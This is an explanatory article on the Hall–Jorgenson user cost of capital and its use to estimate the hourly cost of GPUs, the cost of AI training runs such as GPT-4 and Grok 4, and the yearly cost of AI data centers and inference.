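# The Hall–Jorgenson user cost of capital and the hourly cost of AI compute

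## The formula for the rental price of capital

The user cost of capital, also called the rental price of capital, is the cost of using one unit of a durable asset for one year. It combines the return that lenders and shareholders require on the money tied up in the asset, the value the asset loses over the year, and taxes. Economists use it to study business investment, measure productivity and compare tax systems. It also applies to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). A company that rents GPUs by the hour can see the cost on its invoices, but a company that owns them has to estimate it, because it paid up front and doesn't yet know when it will sell or scrap them.

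Economists usually measure the hourly cost of owning a machine as the rent that a company would have to charge to break even if it bought the machine only to rent it out. Besides paying for electricity and repairs, an owner has money tied up in the machine, which loses value. Dividing the purchase price by a guess at the machine's lifetime hours leaves out the return on that money and treats an hour on a new machine as equal to an hour on an old one.

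### Lending the money or buying the machine

Suppose an investor has q dollars, the acquisition price of one machine. She can lend the money at the required return r and have q(1 + r) at the end of the year. Or she can buy the machine, rent it out for c, and sell it at the end of the year. If the machine loses a share d of its market value over the year (its economic depreciation), the sale brings in q(1 − d), and she ends up with c + q(1 − d). If renting out machines paid better than lending, more investors would buy machines and rents would fall. If it paid worse, nobody would buy. In equilibrium the two choices leave her with the same sum:

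c + q(1 − d) = q(1 + r)

which gives

c = q(r + d).

*The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a set of online teaching notes, reaches the same result in continuous time by comparing buying capital with depositing the money in a bank.

If a GPU costs $40,000 to buy and install, r is 8% and d is 32%, the user cost is 40% of $40,000, or $16,000 a year. Of that, $3,200 is the return on the money and $12,800 is lost value. A year has 8,760 hours, so an hour costs about $1.83 before power and upkeep. This assumes the rent is paid in one sum at the end of the year. If it were paid evenly through the year, it could be about 4% lower, near $1.76 an hour. The $1.83 is the cost of each hour the chip is available, so if the chip sits idle half the time, each busy hour costs $3.65.

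In the second year the chip is worth $27,200, and the same percentages give a rent of $10,880, or $1.24 an hour. In the third year the rent falls to about $0.84 an hour. Discounted at 8%, the declining rents add up to exactly $40,000, so a buyer who pays that price breaks even. Analysts also use a capital recovery factor to compute equal yearly payments that recover the same amount over a fixed life.

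The example assumes that the owner could sell the chip for its market value at any time. But the $40,000 includes installation, which a second-hand buyer will not pay for. The first-year loss on the full installed cost may therefore be larger than the fall in the chip's price.

### Wear and falling prices

The rate d covers two quite different losses. One is physical decay, δ: some chips fail, and others become less reliable. The other is the fall in the price of equivalent new machines. A used GPU competes with whatever a buyer could get new for the same money, so when new hardware gets cheaper or better, the used one loses value even if it works perfectly. Writing Δq for the expected change in the price of an equivalent new machine over the year, the formula becomes

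c = q(r + δ) − Δq.

When prices fall, Δq is negative and the rent goes up. Suppose 3% of a fleet fails each year and equivalent new chips get 30% cheaper. The fleet then keeps 0.97 × 0.70, or about 68%, of its starting value, which matches the 32% loss in the example. With the same failure rate and steady prices, d would be only 3% and the GPU would cost $4,400 a year, or about $0.50 an hour. On these numbers, the expected fall in price accounts for nearly three quarters of the $16,000. Estimating how fast GPUs actually lose value requires market evidence.

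An expected fall in chip prices raises the rental price of chips today. An owner who buys this year pays the current price, but next year her chips will sell at the new, lower price. She has to recover the difference from this year's users, or she would do better to lend her money and buy later. Rents fall next year, when q itself is lower.

Jorgenson and Siebert (1968), in *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior*, describe the same effect from the firm's side. Other things equal, rapidly rising prices for capital goods encourage firms to use more capital, because the owner expects a gain. They fitted two versions of the theory to fifteen large American companies, including IBM. In one version, firms counted gains and losses on their assets when deciding how much to invest. In the other, firms treated these gains and losses as transitory and ignored them. The choice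 between the versions matters greatly for hardware that loses value as fast as a GPU. An owner who ignored the fall in price would put the chip's cost at $0.50 an hour and rent it out at a heavy loss.

The rent includes only the expected fall in a chip's value. If a much better chip appears without warning, the old ones lose value and their owners bear the loss, because they cannot charge last year's customers for it.

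### From a theory of investment to a theory of tax

The formula became established in economics through Dale Jorgenson's *Capital Theory and Investment Behavior* (1963). Others had already written about the cost of capital. According to Fernald's intellectual biography, *Dale W. Jorgenson* (2022), his contribution was to derive from that concept an investment equation that economists could estimate. A firm that maximizes its value adds capital until the last unit produces just enough to cover its user cost. That condition determines how much capital the firm wants, and investment follows, with delays for ordering and building. Earlier empirical work on investment had mostly tried plausible variables such as profits, sales and interest rates.

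Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, derived the rent without any investor who chooses between lending and buying. He started from the price of the machine, which must equal the discounted value of all the services it will yet provide. For a machine at time s, whose services shrink at the rate δ, that is

q(s) = ∫ e^(−(r + δ)(t − s)) c(t) dt,

where the integral runs from s onward. Differentiating with respect to s gives q′ = (r + δ)q − c, where q′ is the rate at which the price of a new machine changes. Rearranging gives c = q(r + δ) − q′, the continuous-time form of the equation above.

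Jorgenson called c the implicit rental value of the capital services that a firm supplies to itself. He argued that the firm should charge itself this rent and maximize profit at each moment as if it were a tenant. To calculate the rent, the firm needs only the asset's current price, the current required return, the rate of decay and the rate at which the price is changing now. The owner of a GPU does not need to know whether it will last four years or seven, provided she can forecast its value a year from now.

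Two of Jorgenson's simplifications need care when the asset is a chip. He assumed that firms use their capital fully, so the formula doesn't show how to charge for idle hours. He also assumed that a constant share of the capital stock needs replacing each year. This is false of a single chip, which may run at full speed until it fails, but it describes a large fleet better. Jorgenson appealed to a theorem from renewal theory, which says that replacements settle at a constant proportion of the stock once the stock is constant or growing at a steady rate, whatever the pattern of individual failures.

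The 1963 article already included taxes. Hall and Jorgenson (1967), in *Tax policy and investment behavior*, added much more of the tax code and, as Fernald describes, used the model to estimate how changes in tax law alter investment over time. They studied the investment incentives that the United States had introduced since the war. *Effects of Tax Policy on Investment in Manufacturing* (1968) lists the main ones: faster depreciation methods from 1954, a tax credit for investment and shorter tax lives for equipment in 1962, and a cut in tax rates in 1964. Each measure changes the rent an owner must charge, even if the price of the machine and the required return stay the same.

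### The tax multiplier

A profit tax takes a share τ of the rent, leaving the owner (1 − τ)c. But she can also deduct the cost of the machine from taxable profit, all at once or over some years. If z is the present value of those deductions per dollar spent, they save her τz in tax per dollar. If there is also an investment tax credit at rate k, her net outlay on a machine is q(1 − k − τz). Summers (1987), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, calls this kind of net figure the effective purchase price.

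Rents that start at c and decline with the value of the machine have a present value of c/(r + d). To break even, the owner needs the after-tax value of those rents to equal her net outlay:

(1 − τ)c/(r + d) = q(1 − k − τz)

so that

c = q(r + d) × (1 − k − τz)/(1 − τ).

The last factor is the tax multiplier. Here r is the return investors require after the company has paid its profit tax.

Leaving out the deductions makes a large difference. The tax version of the formula in *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* includes the credit but omits z, which amounts to assuming that the owner can never deduct the cost of the machine. At a 21% tax rate with no credit, the multiplier would be 1.27, and the GPU would cost over $20,000 a year.

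Current US law taxes equipment much more lightly than that. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, and there is no general investment credit for servers, so k is zero. Ordinary depreciation rules put computers in a five-year class and commercial buildings in a 39-year class. For equipment, the ordinary schedule is now mostly a fallback, because a law of July 2025 permanently restored a 100% first-year deduction for qualifying property acquired after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026, Notice 2026-11). Servers qualify because the deduction covers equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less, but ordinary office and data center buildings do not.

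With the full write-off, z is 1, so the multiplier is (1 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or 1. The government in effect pays 21% of the machine's price, through lower tax in the year of purchase, and takes 21% of the rents. Because the two shares are equal, the owner breaks even at the same rent as if there were no tax.

The five-year schedule deducts 20%, 32%, 19.2%, 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76% of the cost over six tax years. The table discounts these deductions at 8%, with the first at the time of purchase and the rest at yearly intervals. It discounts the building's 39 equal deductions the same way.

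| Tax treatment | z at 8% | Tax multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-year write-off | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% in the first year, the rest on the five-year schedule | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Five-year schedule only | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Building over 39 years | 0.33 | 1.18 |

For the $40,000 GPU, the ordinary schedule would add about $530 a year to the rent, or 6 cents an hour. The effect is proportionally larger for buildings. A building that costs $1 million and loses 3% of its value a year would have a user cost of $110,000 without the tax, and the multiplier raises that to about $130,000.

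The 40% row applies to some hardware already in use. Under the earlier law, the first-year deduction was shrinking and stood at 40% for equipment that entered service in 2025. The IRS notice keeps an old rule that property bought under a binding written contract signed on or before January 19, 2025 does not count as acquired after that date, however late it is delivered. The 40% rule therefore covers chips that a company ordered under a binding contract in 2024 and installed in 2025.

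A company also gets the full value of a deduction only if it has profits to set it against. A company that is losing money has to carry the deduction forward. Waiting three years at a discount rate of 8% cuts z to 0.79 and raises the multiplier to about 1.05, which is worse than a profitable company would get from the ordinary schedule.

### Tideman's objection

In *Measuring the Cost of Capital Services*, a paper for the US Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis, Tideman (1976) argued that the Hall–Jorgenson formula is correct in the special case where the machine's services decay exponentially, the deductions match the true loss of value, and there is neither inflation nor a tax credit, but can be wrong otherwise. His counterexample was a tax rule under which the owner deducts the whole price on the fifth anniversary of the purchase. Even without inflation or a credit, his formula and Hall and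 Jorgenson's generally give different rents.

One difficulty with the formula is that it needs two discount rates. Rents tend to rise with the general price level, so it makes sense to discount today's level of rents at a real rate, the required return minus inflation. The law fixes depreciation deductions in dollars at the time of purchase, so inflation erodes their real value and they should be discounted at the nominal rate. Tideman objected that Hall and Jorgenson did not distinguish between the two rates.

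With a nominal return of 8% and inflation of 3%, the real return is about 5%. Discounting the building's deductions at 5% instead of 8% gives a multiplier of 1.14, when the correct figure is 1.18. For servers on the five-year schedule, the error is smaller (1.02 instead of 1.03) because the deductions arrive before inflation erodes much of their value. Under the full write-off, the choice of rate doesn't matter because the whole deduction comes at the start, so z is 1 at any discount rate.

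The rest of the formula still requires care with inflation. The 32% in the GPU example is a fall in the chip's dollar price, so it already includes the effect of general inflation and should be used with the nominal 8% return. Using it with a real return of 5% would give $14,800 a year, which is 7.5% too low.

Tideman also disagreed with the treatment of interest. Companies can deduct the interest they pay, and Hall and Jorgenson allowed for this by lowering the discount rate. Tideman thought interest should be a separate deduction, like depreciation. The write-off does not settle this disagreement, but the choice barely changes the rent on a GPU. Suppose debt at 6% always funds half the chip's value. In the first year, the company pays $1,200 of interest on its $40,000 machine and saves $252 in tax. Lowering the discount rate from 8% to 7.37% reduces the rent by the same $252. Tideman's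 method reduces it by $319, because the rent is taxable and a dollar of tax saved can therefore replace more than a dollar of rent. The difference is $67 a year, or less than a cent an hour.

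## Epoch AI's estimates of what a training run costs

AI companies seldom disclose the cost of training a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates it from public information about chips, prices and training times. A training run doesn't use up its chips, which can then do other work, so the estimator has to decide how much of their purchase price to charge to the run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) charges each run for the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. The hardware charge is an amortized cost, which is the part of an asset's purchase cost assigned to one project.

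### From the price of a chip to an hourly charge

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of one chip and add the cost of the equipment it needs. They found that a complete Nvidia server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the eight GPUs inside it. Network equipment between servers makes up about 19% of a cluster's cost, which adds another 23% to the cost per chip. Nvidia's A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, but comes to about $30,700 with its share of the server (a factor of 1.66) and the network.

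Google does not sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated their value at about $5,000 a chip, before server and network costs, by taking the geometric mean of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. Their figures for Google's models are therefore less certain than those for models trained on GPUs.

Epoch AI assumes that a chip loses value as fast as new chips improve. The computing performance that a dollar buys had been growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 10^0.14 = 1.38. After one year, a working chip is therefore worth 1/1.38, or 72%, of its original price. The equivalent continuous rate of loss is 0.14 × ln 10, or about 32% a year. The loss over a full year is only 28% because the rate applies to a shrinking value.

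If q is the acquisition cost per chip and t is the number of years between the chip's arrival on the market and the start of training, the chip's value at the start is

V = q × e^(−0.32t)

and the charge for each hour of training is

V × 0.32 / 8,760.

Multiplying the hourly charge for a chip by the number of chip-hours gives the hardware cost of the run. The charge should fall a little during the run, but Cottier and colleagues hold it constant because they can often estimate chip-hours when they don't know the number of chips or the length of the run. This makes little difference for a run of a few months. To get the hourly cost of electricity, they multiply the hardware's rated power by the share it typically draws (75% for GPUs), by an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and by the average industrial price of electricity.

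### The user cost without a required return

Cottier and colleagues' hardware charge is a special case of the user cost, with a required return of zero and a tax multiplier of 1, though they do not cite Hall and Jorgenson. The annual charge for a chip worth V is then c = Vd, where d is the depreciation rate. Epoch's hourly charge is this amount, with d at 32%, divided by the number of hours in a year.

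Epoch AI states that its estimates exclude financing, by which it means interest on a loan to buy the hardware. They also exclude the return on a company's own money. The missing tax term matters much less, since the tax multiplier for servers is close to 1. The estimates also leave out the data center building, its staff and its maintenance.

Epoch AI's d includes only the fall in the price of equivalent new hardware. They set physical decay to zero because Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty. As evidence, they cite the training of BLOOM, an open language model, during which one or two of 384 GPUs failed each week. They calculate that a chip would have lasted 3.7 years on average if every failure had been permanent. About 27% of the fleet would then have been lost each year, nearly as much as the loss from technical progress, so the assumption of zero decay depends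 heavily on the repairs and replacements.

### GPT-4 worked through

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Lee (2025), who used Epoch AI's database, reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the run took 90 to 100 days. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a compilation by the software vendor Klu, reports that it used about 25,000 A100s. These figures are uncertain. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for the database, the database's figures for GPT-4's hardware and training time rest on secondhand reporting.

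The A100 went on sale in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. A 95-day run that ended in mid-August 2022 would have started about 1.75 years after the chips became available, when they would have been worth 57% of their original value.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $30,700 |
| Acquisition cost of 25,000 chips | $770 million |
| Value per chip when training starts | $17,500 |
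| Hardware charge per GPU-hour | $0.64 |
| GPU-hours in 95 days | 57 million |
| Hardware charge for the run | $37 million |
| Electricity, at 9% of the total | $4 million |
| Total without a required return | $40 million |
| Return of 8% a year on the chips' value | $9 million |
| Total with the return | $49 million |

The 9% share for electricity is the average across the models in the study. These rounded inputs give results close to the published figures of $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the run.

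The 8% return raises the hardware charge by about a quarter, from $0.64 to $0.80 per GPU-hour, because 8% is a quarter of 32%. This increase is small compared with the other uncertainties. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% interval for a single model trained on GPUs at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. Those errors could make the estimate too high or too low, but leaving out the return always makes it too low.

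### How much the depreciation rate matters

Cottier and colleagues tested other depreciation rates. Lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year cut their cost estimates by 15% on average. Raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%, and an extreme rate of 0.30 increased them by 30%. The effects are modest because a higher rate reduces what the chip is worth when training starts but increases the share of that value lost during the run.

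For GPT-4 the two effects nearly cancel. Its chips had been on the market for 1.75 years, so the charge is proportional to d × e^(−1.75d), which peaks when d is about 57% a year. At that peak, the hardware charge is only 15% higher than at Epoch's rate.

The tests assume that chip values follow a smooth curve from the launch price, but the A100's price may not have. Cottier and colleagues list it at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of about 9% a year. At those prices, the chips would have been worth more when training began than the curve implies, but would have been losing value much more slowly. The hardware charge for GPT-4 would drop to about $15 million and the 8% return would add another $13 million, so the return is a minor correction only if chips lose value quickly.

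Two list prices are weak evidence of what owners expected. Nvidia's much faster H100 came out in September 2022, so an owner that spring had reason to expect the A100 to start losing value faster.

### The gap to cloud prices

Cottier and colleagues' second method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider, normally with a three-year commitment. Its estimates were about twice as high on average as those from the first method. The provider's required return accounts for some of the gap, and idle time probably accounts for more. The first method counts only the hours a run uses, but a cloud provider also has to recover the cost of the hours it fails to rent out.

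Suppose hardware and electricity cost $100 by Epoch's method, including $9 for electricity. Adding the 8% return brings the total to about $123. If the provider rents out an illustrative 80% of its available hours, the hardware cost of each rented hour rises by a quarter and the total reaches about $151. That leaves about $49 of a $200 cloud bill for the building, staff, maintenance and profit. The building alone could account for a good part of that, since servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

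Published cloud prices also overstate what large customers pay. When Cottier and colleagues asked providers for quotes, some were well below the list price. The researchers recommend the ownership method for the largest models, whose developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals. But the price in a private deal must still cover the owner's return and the cost of the building if the owner is to break even. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft's data centers, so the $40 million for GPT-4 is closer to an estimate of the owner's cost than of OpenAI's bill.

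Epoch AI could check its methods against only two models with independently reported costs. One was BLOOM, whose developers had a grant of about €3 million. The final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that it cost about $1.2 million if spending was proportional to energy use. The ownership method gives $0.8 to $0.9 million and the cloud method about $2 million. Adding an 8% return would raise the ownership figure to $1.0 or $1.1 million, closer to the $1.2 million estimate.

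The estimates fit the second model, Meta's OPT-175B, less well. Its training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate is $1.5 million and the ownership estimate is $0.7 million, which is 65% too low. No plausible required return would close that gap. The $2,500 may have been a rental price, which would have included the provider's other costs and profit. It may also be only approximate.

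### Why the growth rate survives

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their sample was 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Calculating costs from cloud prices gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, while leaving out the models trained on TPUs raised it to about 3-fold.

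If r and d are the same for every model, adding the return multiplies every hardware charge by (r + d)/d, or about 1.25. This raises the trend line without changing its slope. Electricity has no such markup, but its share of the cost is too small to matter much. A changing required return would affect the slope slightly. If r had risen from 4% in 2016 to 10% in 2023, leaving out the return would have lowered measured growth by about 2% a year, so the true rate would have been about 2.45-fold a year instead of 2.4.

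The same reasoning applies to the study's best-known forecast, that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year gives $1.1 billion. Across the interval for the growth rate alone, the projected cost ranges from about $560 million to $2.3 billion. Including an 8% return would make the cost reach $1 billion less than three months earlier.

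### Epoch's figures since 2024

Epoch AI's current list of training costs still shows costs growing 2.4-fold a year. The most expensive model on the list is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $500 million to train, in 2023 dollars. Extrapolating the trend from GPT-4 gives about $300 million for that date. Epoch AI's earlier paper, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

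Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train and priced them in two ways. Renting at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gave a median of $490 million, and depreciation plus electricity gave the same figure. This is puzzling because rent should also cover a return on the hardware and the cost of the building, and Epoch mentions neither in describing the second method. Electricity comes to roughly $40 million at the middle of Epoch's price range, which leaves $450 million for depreciation, or $1.83 an hour. If Epoch used a depreciation rate near 32%, adding an 8% return would raise the total to about $600 million. Either Epoch overestimated depreciation or the owners of H100s were renting them out for less than the cost of owning them. We would need evidence on rents and resale values to tell which.

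Epoch has also come to rely more on rental prices alone. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $390 million. Rent is the right measure because OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same price range for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

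No model from 2026 appears on Epoch's cost list, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The highest published estimate is therefore half the forecast figure, with a month to go. A billion-dollar run may well have happened without enough public information for Epoch to estimate its cost. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so such a run would take about a tenth of that.

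However, larger budgets do not always lead to larger final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although it projected that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of that 2024 spending, and that most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

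### Amortized cost or purchase cost

Buying GPT-4's hardware cost about 20 times as much as the training run did by Epoch's method. The run cost, with a return on capital added, is the right figure for deciding whether a model was worth training or for comparing it with another project on the same chips. This figure assumes that the chips can be used or sold after the run. By Epoch's curve, the GPT-4 cluster was still worth about $400 million when training ended.

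A company that has no chips and can't rent them must raise the purchase cost before it can start. Purchase cost is also the better guide to financial risk, since a developer that buys a cluster for one model and finds no other use for it could lose far more than the amortized cost. However, Epoch's purchase figures use the earliest known price of each chip. At the 2022 price, the GPT-4 cluster would have cost about $640 million.

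People who discuss training costs in public often don't make clear which cost they mean. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues interpreted this as an amortized cost. If he meant the price of the hardware, the amortized cost would be about $50 million, assuming the same ratio between the two as for GPT-4.

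## The yearly cost of a data center and the hourly cost of inference

Epoch AI's training estimates leave out the return on capital. Its newer model of a whole data center includes it, and so do some estimates of the cost of inference, which means running a trained AI model for users. These calculations assume that the hardware lasts a fixed number of years and spread its price over those years in equal payments with interest, so they don't require a forecast of what a chip will be worth next year.

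### Equal payments over a fixed life

If an owner receives a payment A at the end of each year for n years, the payments have a present value of A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r. Setting that equal to the purchase price q and solving for A gives

A = q × r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n).

The fraction multiplying q is the capital recovery factor, which banks also use to set the payments on a fixed-rate loan. For five years at 8%, the factor is 0.2505, so $100 of hardware costs $25.05 a year. At an interest rate of zero, the factor is 1/n, so the same hardware costs $20 a year. This yearly cost equals straight-line depreciation, the method companies commonly use in their accounts.

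The factor assumes that hardware earns the same rent every year for n years and is then worth nothing. Rents follow a very different path under the user cost with 32% annual depreciation.

| Charge on $100 of hardware at r = 8% | Straight-line accounting | Capital recovery factor | User cost, d = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $20.00 | $25.05 | $40.00 |
| Year 2 | $20.00 | $25.05 | $27.20 |
| Year 3 | $20.00 | $25.05 | $18.50 |
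| Year 4 | $20.00 | $25.05 | $12.58 |
| Year 5 | $20.00 | $25.05 | $8.55 |
| Value left after year 5 | $0 | $0 | $14.54 |
| Present value of charges and remaining value | $79.85 | $100 | $100 |

An owner who charged only the accounting depreciation would recover about $80 of every $100 in present value. The other two methods break even, but they assume different timing for the hardware's loss of value. Equal rents for five years imply that the hardware is worth $83 after one year, a loss of 17%. The percentage loss then grows each year until it reaches 100% in the fifth. If the hardware instead loses a steady 32% a year, it is worth $68 after one year. The first-year interest is $8 either way, so all of the $15 difference between the two charges comes from the faster loss of value.

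The user cost then falls because the hardware has less value left to lose and ties up less money. An owner who still asked $25 in the third year would be competing with newer machines that do the same work for $18.50.

The capital recovery factor also ignores the hardware's residual value. If the owner can sell the hardware for $14.54 after five years, equal payments of $22.57 are enough. Commercial models often allow for this. The *AI Cloud TCO Model*, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis sells to investors and cloud companies, includes both the cost of capital and the chips' residual value.

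Equal payments give a reasonable average cost for a machine that its owner keeps for five years, but they can be badly wrong for a single year or for a fast-growing fleet. If a company has doubled its hardware purchases every year for five years, more than half of its fleet is in its first year. The user cost then averages $31 per $100 of original price, compared with $25 using the capital recovery factor.

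### Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center

In 2026 Epoch AI modeled the annual cost of a typical AI data center owned and operated by one of the large American cloud companies. The center has one gigawatt of power capacity for its computing equipment, not counting cooling. It costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch built on an earlier model by Amelia Michael, in which a 100-megawatt center with H100 servers cost $10.8 million per megawatt a year. Epoch scaled up the center, replaced the H100 servers with Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 NVL72 racks, and updated some prices.

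Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so every billion dollars of servers adds $240 million to the annual cost and every billion dollars of buildings adds $130 million. Both factors use the weighted average cost of capital for the computer services industry as the discount rate. A factor of 0.24 is consistent with a five-year life at a discount rate of about 6.5%, or a life of five and a half years at about 9%. At those rates, the building factor implies a life of 11 or 14 years, respectively.

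The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. This $6 billion difference implies that the model includes about $31 billion of equipment, because shortening the life from seven years to three raises the capital recovery factor by about 0.196, almost regardless of the interest rate. Since the totals are rounded, the equipment figure could be anywhere from $26 billion to $36 billion.

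An independent estimate falls near the bottom of that range. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, with roughly two-thirds (about $27 billion) going to computing equipment and the rest (about $14 billion) to real estate and power infrastructure. Applying Epoch's two factors to these sums gives $8.3 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion on Epoch's assumptions, for a total of $8.9 billion before maintenance, staff and property taxes. The two estimates are close, given how much costs vary from site to site.

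With $27 billion of equipment, a return of 8% and depreciation of 32%, the user cost of the same data center would total about $13 billion in the first year and $7 billion in the third. Epoch gets the same totals by assuming lifespans of three and seven years, respectively. Its range can therefore be read as uncertainty about how long chips last or as the difference between a new data center and one in its third year, and the evidence on chip lifespans matters for both readings.

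Epoch AI treats land separately because land does not wear out as servers and buildings do. The annual charge is the discount rate times the price of the land, which is the user cost with d set to zero. The capital recovery factor also approaches the discount rate as an asset's life becomes very long. If the owner expects land prices to rise, the true user cost is lower than this charge.

The model counts payroll taxes and property taxes on real estate and equipment, allowing for the discounts that states and towns give large data centers. It sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment. It also omits the tax on profits, which makes no difference for servers under the current full write-off. For buildings, the tax multiplier of about 1.18 would add at most $320 million a year on Van Nieuwerburgh's $14 billion, or 4% of the total yearly cost. The addition is probably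 smaller because some of the power and cooling equipment qualifies for faster deductions than the building.

### From megawatts to GPU-hours

To convert the annual total into an hourly cost, we need the number of GPUs. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a comparison of data centers on the ground and in orbit, the computer scientist Kees van Berkel (2026) assumes 8,000 racks per gigawatt at 120 kilowatts each. With 72 GPUs per rack, that makes 576,000 GPUs and about 5 billion GPU-hours a year. Epoch's $8.5 billion is therefore $1.68 per available GPU-hour, including electricity.

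This may be too low, because network switches, storage and other equipment outside the racks also draw power. An online essay, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), counts about 5,500 of the same racks, or 400,000 GPUs, per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI assumes that a data center draws 1.14 times as much power as its computing equipment. At the essay's density, Epoch's center, with one gigawatt of computing equipment, would hold about 456,000 GPUs, and the cost would rise to $2.13 an hour.

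Both figures spread the cost over every hour of the year. Epoch AI uses a utilization rate of 71% only to calculate electricity use. If GPUs were also busy 71% of the time, a busy hour would cost about $2.40 to $3.00. However, the power figure is a poor guide to the number of idle hours, because a busy chip often runs below its maximum power. A data center can therefore draw 71% of its rated power while nearly all its chips are working.

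### The cost of a busy hour

Idle time is hard to avoid in inference because demand changes over the day, and a provider with enough chips to answer quickly at the busiest hour will have spare chips at other times. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) therefore defines the cost per GPU-hour as total cost divided by the GPU-hours delivered to workloads.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, calculate such a cost to study how AI companies should charge for reasoning that the user never sees. They start with an eight-GPU server at $285,000 and add 18% for networking and storage. They spread the total over five years at 9.33% interest and allow 3.5% of the capital each year for operations. The server draws 10.2 kilowatts, which they multiply by 1.1, and housing it in a data center costs $150 per kilowatt per month.

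| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Server with networking and storage | $336,300 |
| Capital recovery factor, five years at 9.33% | 0.259 |
| Yearly capital charge | $87,200 |
| Operations | $11,800 |
| Hosting | $20,200 |
| Total per year | $119,200 |
| Per available GPU-hour | $1.70 |
| Per busy GPU-hour at 70% utilization | $2.43 |

Electricity is an additional cost. Feng and Stiller assume a price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and that a working GPU draws 35% to 90% of its rated power. At the midpoint of that range, a 700-watt chip uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. The inputs are assumptions informed by public prices, not a supplier's actual costs.

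Their method has no separate charge for the building because the hosting fee is already a rent, from which the landlord has to recover the building's cost plus a return. The capital recovery factor therefore applies only to the equipment that the provider owns.

Without interest, the yearly capital charge would be one fifth of $336,300, or $67,260, and an available hour would cost $1.42 instead of $1.70. Interest therefore raises the full hourly cost by 20%. The exact rate matters less than including interest at all, since using 8% instead of 9.33% would save only about 4 cents an hour.

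| Utilization | Five years at 9.33% | Five years, no interest | First-year user cost, d = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.70 | $1.42 | $2.44 |
| 90% | $1.89 | $1.57 | $2.71 |
| 70% | $2.43 | $2.02 | $3.48 |
| 50% | $3.40 | $2.83 | $4.88 |

The last column uses the same 9.33% return but replaces the equal payments with the user cost of new hardware. On this basis, an hour at 70% utilization would cost about $1.96 by the third year.

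Utilization has a larger effect than interest. At 70% utilization, idle time adds 73 cents to the cost of each busy hour, while interest adds 41 cents. If utilization falls from 70% to 50%, the cost per busy hour rises by 40%, twice the increase from including interest. Two careful estimates for the same server can therefore differ by a dollar or more per busy hour if they are based on different forecasts of demand.

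The average cost of a busy hour is the right figure for setting prices that must cover the cost of the whole fleet, but it overstates the cost when the owner is deciding whether to run an extra job overnight on chips that would otherwise sit idle. The owner has already paid for those hours, so the job costs little more than its electricity. It becomes expensive only if it displaces other work or requires the owner to buy more chips.

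These choices can change a study's conclusions. Feng and Stiller had AI models attempt 106 programming tasks either once or eight times each. They calculated which option would be more profitable for a cloud provider that received half of the customer's bill and paid for the computing. For one model, Qwen3.8 with its reasoning mode off, eight attempts were more profitable when the customer paid for every attempt, but one was more profitable when the customer paid a fixed price per task. This result held across repeated runs as long as a busy GPU-hour cost between $2.00 and $3.08.

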